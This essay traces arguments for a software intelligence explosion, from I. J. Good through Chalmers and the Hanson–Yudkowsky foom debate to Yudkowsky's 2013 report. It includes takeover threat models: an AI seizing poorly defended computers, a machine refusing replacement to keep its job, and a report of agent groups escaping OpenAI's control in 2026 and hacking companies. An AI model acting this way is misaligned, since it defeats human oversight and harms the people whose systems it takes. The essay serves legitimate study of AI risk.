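# Intellectual precursors of the software intelligence explosion argument

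## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion of 1965

Artificial intelligence improves through better hardware and better software. Researchers call the hardware compute, and use the same word for the calculations it performs when they train an AI system, run it or test a research idea. Software is nearly everything else. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, includes in software the system's structure, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good data, and the "scaffolding" that lets a model use tools or work in a chain with other models. Better software gets more out of the same chips. The report cites an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

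An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, caused by machines designing better machines. The software intelligence explosion argument holds that software improvements alone could cause one. Once AI systems can do AI research, they find software improvements, the improved systems do the next round of research on the same chips, and the loop repeats. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, single out this loop because a developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Several factors could slow the loop. Discoveries tend to take more effort as the easy ones run out, experiments need compute and training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run can take three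 months or more. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on whether research effort grows faster than discoveries get harder. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, though consistent with an explosion.

The core of this argument is much older than the systems it now concerns. Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked closely with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. He then helped to design the Manchester Mark 1, an early computer that kept its program in memory, as Cox recounts in *Good, Irving John [Jack]* (2013). He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and stayed in Virginia until his death.

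Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of it concerns the brain, and how networks of neurons might store memory and meaning. The intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph near the beginning, with four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
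2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition and his claim about design imply only that the machine is a better designer than any human, but "even better machines" has to mean machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself.

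Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition determines whether people can safely stop inventing, but the explosion does not depend on it. Good took the condition seriously. He thought the machine might be worth a "megakeynes" to the world, a million times one economist's valuation of John Maynard Keynes, but added that whether that value would be positive or negative was uncertain, because the human race might become redundant.

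Good also considered a science fiction story he had come across, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". This answer covers a machine that objects to being replaced, but not a machine with no wish to change or people who forbid the work. Chalmers regards such failures of motivation as the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

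### The missing premise

Good's premises do not guarantee the intelligence explosion that he said would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 1 unit of intelligence, its successor adds 1/2 a unit, the next adds 1/4, and so on without end. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain after n machines is 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which never reaches 2. This is true even if the redesigns speed up. If the first takes a year, the next six months and the next three, infinitely many generations fit into two years and the gain still stays below 2. The ceiling could be far above human level, but Good's premises do not determine how high it is.

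An assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis would close the gap: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If G is a system's intelligence and G′ is the highest intelligence of any system it can create, then under the thesis a system that exceeds another by some factor in G exceeds it by at least the same factor in G′. If people build a machine δ times as intelligent as they are, with δ greater than 1, that machine can create something at least δ times as intelligent as the best thing people can create, and so at least δ times as intelligent as itself. When this step is repeated, the machine of generation n has at least δⁿ times human intelligence. At 10% a generation, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase.

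Chalmers uses a case of diminishing gains to show how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase yields only a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%.

The exponent in δⁿ counts generations, but an explosion has to happen in years or less, and Good did not say how long a generation would take. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Forethought treats this interval as a central quantity and expects a period of ever-faster growth to end when the interval cannot get any shorter.

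The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever-smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his version of the argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step. The reply is logically correct, but stipulating such gains cannot show that machines capable of them will exist. Chalmers accepted this. He wrote that the prospects for a full-blown explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of "intelligence space", and regretted that none of his commentators had examined either.

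Chalmers offers little evidence of his own for the thesis. He observes that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. He adds that the thesis need not hold for all systems or to infinity. It might be enough for it to hold for about a hundred generations within one suitable class of machines. He also says it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of possible intelligence.

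Chalmers lists several objections to the thesis. People may already be near an upper limit on intelligence, human ability may be too low to start the process, or returns may diminish. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these. Intelligence might also be a poor guide to design ability. Measurement is another problem, because if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. The thesis therefore means little until someone says which scale matters and why.

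In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the Turing example is a single observation from the very early history of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. They leave the thesis unsupported but do not show that it is false.

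Thorstad has evidence of diminishing returns in research generally. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips only by using far more labour and capital. This evidence applies less clearly to a self-improving machine, because each new machine in Good's process adds research ability, whereas the chip industry had to add researchers separately. Progress can therefore accelerate even as discoveries get harder, if the machines improve fast enough to compensate, but Good gave no reason to think they would.

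A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much Good's bare argument leaves out by applying it to teaching. A superteacher would be a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Few people would believe this. Chalmers suggests in reply that the argument fails because it is not clear that anyone can train a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. A defender of Good can say that machine design differs from teaching in both respects, but has to argue for the difference.

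### Bowden's objection

Good's paper answers an economic objection to building intelligent machines. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man because, as Good reported it, "it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method". Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He conceded that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, then at double the cost the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence.

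Nothing in the paper supports the figure of double. Twice the money might buy two machines, or one that thinks twice as fast, but two people of ordinary ability do not far surpass everyone else at everything. Later evidence is also discouraging. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that pattern holds, each doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount of performance. Good's claim depended on whether one such gain would take a machine from ordinary ability to far beyond the cleverest person, which he had no means of measuring.

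The reply does not depend on the number, though. Good guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. On the valuation he used, a megakeynes was at least 10¹⁷ pounds. If an ultraintelligent machine were worth anything like that, it would hardly matter whether it cost twice or a hundred times as much as a human-level machine. The reply still depends on the assumption, again about returns, that some affordable amount of extra spending would take a machine past human ability.

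Bowden's comparison is weaker today for a reason that Good did not give. Parents and schools have to raise and educate each person separately, over decades, while a company can copy a trained AI system onto every chip it has. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Human-level machines would then be well worth the expense even without ultraintelligence.

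### New equipment and the twentieth century

Paying double and acquiring new equipment both suggest a machine that improves by adding hardware, as does the rest of Good's design. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of components working at once. He reasoned that computers would probably come to operate about a million times faster than neurons, but that the cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons and works in parallel far more than any computer of the time. He was not entirely certain that the machine would be ultraparallel, because one made of reliable parts might need fewer operations than a brain. Still, he settled on a very large artificial neural network with access to an ordinary electronic computer. Many of the network's elements might contain a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver.

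Good's radio design barely separates hardware from software. Two artificial neurons connect by using the same or nearby radio frequencies. The accuracy of the tuning represents the strength of the connection, and the machine learns by improving the tuning. Changing a connection's strength therefore means physically adjusting the equipment, whereas developers today store connection strengths as numbers and can change them without altering the chip.

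Good never asked how far a machine could improve using only the hardware it already had, so the software-only loop should not be read back into his 1965 paper. His argument does allow for such a loop, since a better machine might be the same machine with a better program, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors. Chalmers comes closer to the idea. He suggests that programming ability could replace general intelligence in the argument, and he considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware on the way to human-level AI. Good also began the process with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, which Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued is a higher starting point than necessary.

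Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected close collaboration between people and computers to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for the rest of the work. No such machine was built. The failed forecast is evidence against his judgement of how hard the problem was, and perhaps against his confidence in speculative engineering more generally. It neither refutes nor supports his claim that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, because that claim is only about what would happen if one were built. Refuting it would require building a machine that met the definition and finding that it failed to produce much better successors even when unobstructed.

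## Whether one AI project could outrun the world: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion describes a machine and its successors, with no rivals and no surrounding economy. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much this leaves out in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. They debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley's guide, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded, collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

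"Foom" is an informal name for a very fast intelligence explosion, usually one centred on a single AI project. The word covers both how fast an AI improves and whether the gains stay inside one project (a local takeoff) or spread through the economy as they arise (a global one). A takeoff can be fast or local without being both. The whole world economy could start doubling every month with no project in charge of it, or one project could slowly pull ahead of everyone else over ten years. Yudkowsky predicted a takeoff that was both fast and local. In a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, he defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

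Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. He thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### An optimiser that rewrites itself

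Yudkowsky started from the idea of an optimisation process, anything that can hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Jumbling car parts at random will almost never produce a vehicle, so whatever reliably produces vehicles is optimising a great deal. Natural selection and human engineering both qualify, but Yudkowsky argued that neither had done much to rewrite the machinery that does the optimising. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not improve natural selection. People built science and industry with much the same brains as the first farmers had. The rare exceptions, such as sex in evolution or writing in human history, changed the machinery only slightly, and he thought even these changes had opened new epochs.

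An AI that understood its own code would have no such protected layer. If it designed a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could replace the method it uses in its own thinking and become a better designer.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the payments grow. In Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) the first case is y = mt, where y is the total return, t is time and m is a constant, and the second is dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential. He argued that a whole chain of such feedbacks in an AI should either peter out, because improvements fail to yield further improvements, or explode, rather than follow either equation. A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In one of his examples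 of petering out, a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, optimises itself once, gains perhaps 50% in speed and can then improve itself no further. In another, EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled.

The mathematics allows more outcomes than this. Let dy/dt = myᵏ, where y is now the AI's ability and k sets how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, growth is exponential at a rate set by m, which, as a commenter on the post pointed out, can take any value. If k is less than 1, ability still grows without limit, but by a shrinking percentage each year. If k is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, though this can take a long time. If k is 1.1 and ability initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year, it takes about fourteen years.

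Yudkowsky answered in the comments that people would call only a narrow band of possible speeds gradual, so an AI will probably look either stuck or explosive to them. Another commenter replied that people will do all the early work on the AI and will go on building parts for it, which ties it to the human timescale at the start. That seems right for the early years, but it does not settle how fast progress will be once people are no longer needed.

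In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could make sudden gains by acquiring hardware as well as by rewriting its code. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more computing power legally. Ten thousand times the hardware might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but this would cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement in the code would run on the extra hardware too. Self-improvement in this scenario begins with software on existing computers, but the AI soon acquires more of them, and Yudkowsky never worked out how far it would get on a fixed stock. He did call better hardware "in some ways the least interesting factor", and he thought existing chips were already far faster than anyone knew how to use for thinking.

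Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, and rewrite the standard AI textbook as well as its own code. This threshold is much lower than Good's and close to the starting point of the software intelligence explosion argument.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough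 to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and no group seemed better placed to become UberTool. But as Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) recounts, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

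Yudkowsky called the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". He thought "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse helps an engineer but does not change the engineer's brain. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools. The Engelbart case cannot show what happens when the tool is also the inventor. But it does count against the idea that a few brilliant insights are enough, and a self-rewriting AI would still need a source for its thousands of small improvements.

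Hanson took a similar view of knowledge. He defended Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, arguing that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If so, a clever redesign gains little without a large store of knowledge, which one project would struggle to build alone. Yudkowsky replied that stored facts are useless without good algorithms to use them, and wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

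Hanson listed conditions that determine whether gains stay local and how far a winner pulls ahead. Leaked information and shared technical standards help rivals catch up. Trade also narrows the gap, because a firm that buys inputs from others shares some of its gains with them. He thought that life gained its vast lead over non-life, and humans theirs over other animals, because innovations could hardly cross those boundaries. Farmers and industrialists, in his view, gained far smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

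Yudkowsky accepted the list but expected the opposite outcome for AI. People cannot install an AI's improvements in their own brains, and AI projects with different values have less reason to share than Engelbart had with fellow scientists. The first point explains why people would fall behind an AI, but not why a rival AI would. For that, his argument requires projects to guard their secrets well or to build AIs too different in design to use each other's improvements.

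### An economy of emulated minds

Hanson thought that machine intelligence would probably come first from brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. He guessed this would take two to six decades. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would draw enormous investment to its competitors, and because Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Projects would start selling emulated workers once these cost much less than the wages of the people they could replace. The winners might make trillions, but Hanson did not see how they could take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

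Anyone who has a working emulation can copy it without understanding how it thinks. But every copy needs hardware, so the number of emulations depends on how much hardware is available and how much each one uses. Hanson expected projects to cut the hardware needed per emulation by several orders of magnitude, with easy reductions at first that would soon get hard to find. This is the closest his scenario comes to a software-only loop. Emulations would also help design better chips and speed up the whole economy. Yudkowsky doubted even the early reductions, because he did not see how anyone could make them without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI from scratch.

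Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, challenged the assumption that no project would get far ahead. He argued that a government could scan the brains of a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them, all with the same aims at the outset, on much of the world's hardware. The copies could keep their secrets, check one another's loyalty and return to earlier saved versions if their values drifted. Hanson replied that companies would select people for scanning based on their sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman thought that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands. In his scenario, one project outruns the world mainly because its copies cooperate; better software helps, but the takeover does not depend on an AI that rewrites its own mind.

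### The forecast from past growth

Hanson's growth forecast was based on past jumps in growth rates and did not depend on emulations. A passage from Hanson that Yudkowsky quoted in 2008 lists four occasions when growth jumped to a faster steady rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. Hanson thought the pattern suggested another jump within a century or so. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every "week to a month". Yudkowsky's posts usually argue against the slow end of that range, a doubling every month. Hanson's more recent forecast is slower. According to a 2023 summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the transition would take roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries, and the economy may then double "every few months or faster". The economy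 now doubles about every fifteen years, so doubling every month would be 180 times as fast, and doubling every three months would be 60 times as fast.

Four events are not many to extrapolate from, and Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky instead objected that the forecast seemed to be the same whether the next great invention was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of drugs worth five IQ points each. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years for the drugs, but a month seemed far too slow for the superintelligence. Hanson replied that his figure did not assume any particular invention, and that he had never said the growth rate would be the same for all of them. The reply is fair, but it leaves Hanson with no firm estimate for self-improving AI, the case that interested Yudkowsky.

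### Trends and their causes

Hanson's approach, which forecasters call the outside view, predicts an event from the record of similar events and pays little attention to the details of the new one. Yudkowsky thought this worked well for familiar kinds of problem, such as how late a project will finish, but not for something new in kind, where people will only argue about which past events count as similar. There he preferred a "weak inside view", which reasons from causes and draws only loose conclusions. His main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so it may well break if minds that think a million times faster take over the engineering. Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a pattern in past data may fail when its causes change. Yudkowsky adopted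 the name in the 2013 report.

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface trends and deep causes. He argued that all reasoning uses abstractions that ignore some details, and that the right ones depend on the purpose. A hammer's colour doesn't affect how hard it is to carry, but it matters if someone wants to hang the hammer on a wall. Economists had tested their abstractions about growth on many cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others used.

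Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's views, which he took to predict that the greatest accelerations came with natural selection and human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. The evidence did not fit well. Of five dramatic changes in the fossil record, perhaps two were on the list. Farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing did not plausibly cause farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

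Yudkowsky answered that his theory had never been that simple. He argued that an invention can have huge effects without changing the optimiser, if it opens up many further inventions. The historical record shows progress without much recursion, and his claim was about what happens when recursion is added. This rebuts Hanson's counterexamples, but it also leaves little historical evidence that could confirm the theory. Hanson's tools had been tested, but never on a case in which the inventor was rewriting itself. Yudkowsky gave a plausible account of why that case would be different, but he had no way to measure by how much.

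### Later reassessments

AI did not develop as either of them had expected. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that this makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. But Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff do not depend on emulations. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson observed that recent AI systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He counted both as only weak evidence against foom, because he still thought advanced AI was a long way off. In a June 2022 passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he wrote that foom assumes progress far "lumpier" than the history of innovation, meaning that it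 would come in a few large steps. He added that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup".

Some of this evidence is now dated. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that can automate hours of software work, which is a large part of AI research. They also describe groups of agents that escaped OpenAI's control in the summer of 2026, coordinated to acquire resources and hacked other companies. Hanson's remark about coups would be hard to repeat today. These incidents do not bear on his separate point about the small gap between the leading systems.

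Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" to Hanson. He drew the lesson that reality can be more extreme than the predictions he feels sure of, but he has claimed that events favored his side of the debate over Hanson's. In 2008 he had expected little from adding computing power to an AI with poor algorithms. In 2021 he distinguished the claim that a sufficiently capable AI can improve itself to superintelligence from the claim that performance may rise a great deal before then just from more computing power and longer training. Rivals with enough money can also buy computing power and longer training, so the success of deep learning supports his expectation of speed better than his expectation that one project would leave the rest behind.

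## Returns on cognitive reinvestment in Yudkowsky's 2013 report

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would be different from anything before it, but he did not quantify the difference. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he tried to turn the dispute into a question that economists could work on. He asked how much additional intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and whether it can keep reinvesting the gains. Yudkowsky called this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is one possible answer.

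### A multiplier from nuclear physics

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear fission to explain the idea. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next generation. If k is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. (This k is a multiplier, unlike the exponent k in the growth equation of the previous section.)

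The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, which doubles the number of neutrons in about 1,160 generations. This took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons, released immediately by fission, had a k of only 0.9946 on their own. If they alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a reaction's growth therefore depends on the length of each generation as well as on k.

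Yudkowsky used the reactor to distinguish three views of what AI would do, not as evidence about AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first three values are 6.908, 6.91464 and 6.91465, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. Someone might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies achieved little more than one copy did, and that people were cheaper. Bowden had said much the same on television in 1962.

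In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. This seems to be true of the world economy, where people reinvest their discoveries and growth has been roughly exponential. Growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above 1 and fast reinvestment. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other computers, and can use each gain almost at once to find the next.

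These cases are points on a spectrum, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the spectrum combines several questions into one. A constant k above 1, however large, gives only exponential growth. Growth becomes faster than exponential if k rises as the AI improves, or if each round takes less time than the last.

### Moore's law folded in on itself

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, computer speeds double every 18 months while human researchers with a constant thinking speed do the work. If the researchers are instead programs running on those computers, the first doubling still takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total is 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 36 months, by which time the speed is infinite. Shrinking intervals did not guarantee an explosion in Good's argument, because the gains could shrink too, but here every interval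 brings a full doubling. If the researchers speed up continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, the speed becomes infinite after about 26 months.

Yudkowsky called this argument "fully naive" and did not think it would matter much in practice. He expected physical limits to intervene, and was not sure the curve would have even roughly this shape before then. He also expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and thought an AI in a hurry would not wait for the next generation of hardware. He used the example because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones. The example quantifies his earlier point that Moore's law may not hold once faster minds take over the engineering. He called feeding the gains back in this way "folding in".

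Yudkowsky went further and argued that any smooth rise in difficulty that prevented an explosion would also have prevented human engineers from keeping chip progress exponential, which they did. This argument holds only if the number of engineers stayed the same, but Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. If each doubling had needed three times as many researchers as the one before, Intel could have kept to the trend by tripling its staff each time, but machine researchers that only doubled in speed each time would have fallen behind.

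The real increase was much smaller. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research over about twenty doublings, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. Researchers who became twice as fast with each doubling would easily keep up. The figures therefore support Yudkowsky's argument, even though Bloom and colleagues use them to show that ideas are getting harder to find. But they cover chips, which need factories, and Yudkowsky expected the explosion to come mainly from software. The corresponding ratio for software is r in Davidson's 2023 model.

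### Gains without new chip factories

Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that an AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors. More generally, it assumes that the AI can make large gains from computing power it already has or can "rent or otherwise obtain on short timescales". It would not have to build chip factories or do anything else with a long, unavoidable delay. This assumption is broader than a software-only loop, in which the stock of hardware stays fixed. Renting processors leaves the world's stock unchanged but gives the AI a larger share of it.

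A footnote explains why the AI would start with its code. An investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour beats one that returns 100-fold in a year, if the returns are reinvested every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and 1.001 to the power of 8,760 is about 6,300. The hourly investment reaches 100-fold after about 192 days.

This assumes that the AI can keep finding another 0.1% improvement every hour. If the improvements ran out after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the total gain would be only 2.7-fold and the slow investment would have been the better choice. Yudkowsky accepted that code changes would eventually reach a limit, but he did not estimate how high it was. He still thought an AI would have a huge incentive to improve its code first, in the hope of becoming able to design technology that bypasses ordinary factories.

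His other qualification was that more hardware makes better algorithms more valuable. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. In the same way, adding hardware could push k from below 1 to above it. Yudkowsky worried about an incautious group that gets promising early results and then runs the same AI design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was. If the effect is large, a fixed stock of hardware might be what keeps k below 1, so his case for an explosion does not automatically extend to a software-only loop.

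### Chess programs and brains

Chess shows how much programmers can improve performance through better software. Yudkowsky put the rating of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at around 2,700 and its speed at 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, had a rating of 3,202 on a desktop processor that he put at 2.4 billion operations a second. A 500-point lead means an expected score of about 95%, so the later program was far stronger with about a fifth of the computing power.

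The true gain was probably larger. Hsu (1999) reported in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that 480 custom chips provided most of Deep Blue's computing power, at a sustained rate equivalent to about 8 trillion ordinary operations a second. Yudkowsky appears to have left these chips out of his figure. His figure for the desktop processor is also too low, though by much less, because it matches the clock rate of only one of the four cores. In any case, human programmers made the improvements between Deep Blue and Deep Rybka.

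Yudkowsky thought that most progress in AI had always come from software. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a follow-up for the same institute, found a more even split, with gains from better algorithms roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In chess, hardware seemed to account for about half of progress. But Yudkowsky had pointed out that the enthusiasts working on chess software put in very little effort compared with Intel's work on hardware. If they produced half the progress with a small fraction of the work, the returns on software research were high.

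Programmers also write for the machines they have, which makes the contributions of hardware and software hard to separate. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes two tests, which measure what fraction of the old machine's computing power a new program needs to beat an old one, and how many times the new machine's power the old program needs to compete. In a hypothetical result, the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's power, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. For a software feedback loop on fixed hardware, the 100-fold gain is the relevant one, because the larger figure includes the benefit of adapting to bigger computers.

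Yudkowsky began his own case for an intelligence explosion with human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He conceded that the steps are hard to compare, and that natural selection had probably begun to act more strongly on intelligence, which would have produced more evolution in less time.

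Yudkowsky thought population genetics limited how far this could support the idea of sharply diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 768 generations. If successive improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, evolution would have almost stopped.

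Yudkowsky also argued from brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and additional thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink to save energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he argued that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. In a summary of the report, he cautioned that this growth is not direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

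The evolutionary record is good evidence against the idea that intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware or design effort. But it reflects reproductive success. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a small mental advantage can bring a large reward in a competition for mates, and the same advantage may not help much on a research problem. The record also doesn't cover self-improvement, since no hominid redesigned its own brain. For that, Yudkowsky relied on his 2008 argument that a self-improving mind should either stall or explode.

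### Reasons to expect a fizzle

The survey that Thorstad cites, *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), supports the objection that returns are logarithmic. Yudkowsky agreed that an unchanging chess program needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating. He replied that other investments behave differently, and that our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger to become human.

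The objection also faces the problem of scale that Chalmers raised. A linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning, since every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Grace suggested measuring the output of self-improvement in the same units as the input, which here is research ability. Neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure that.

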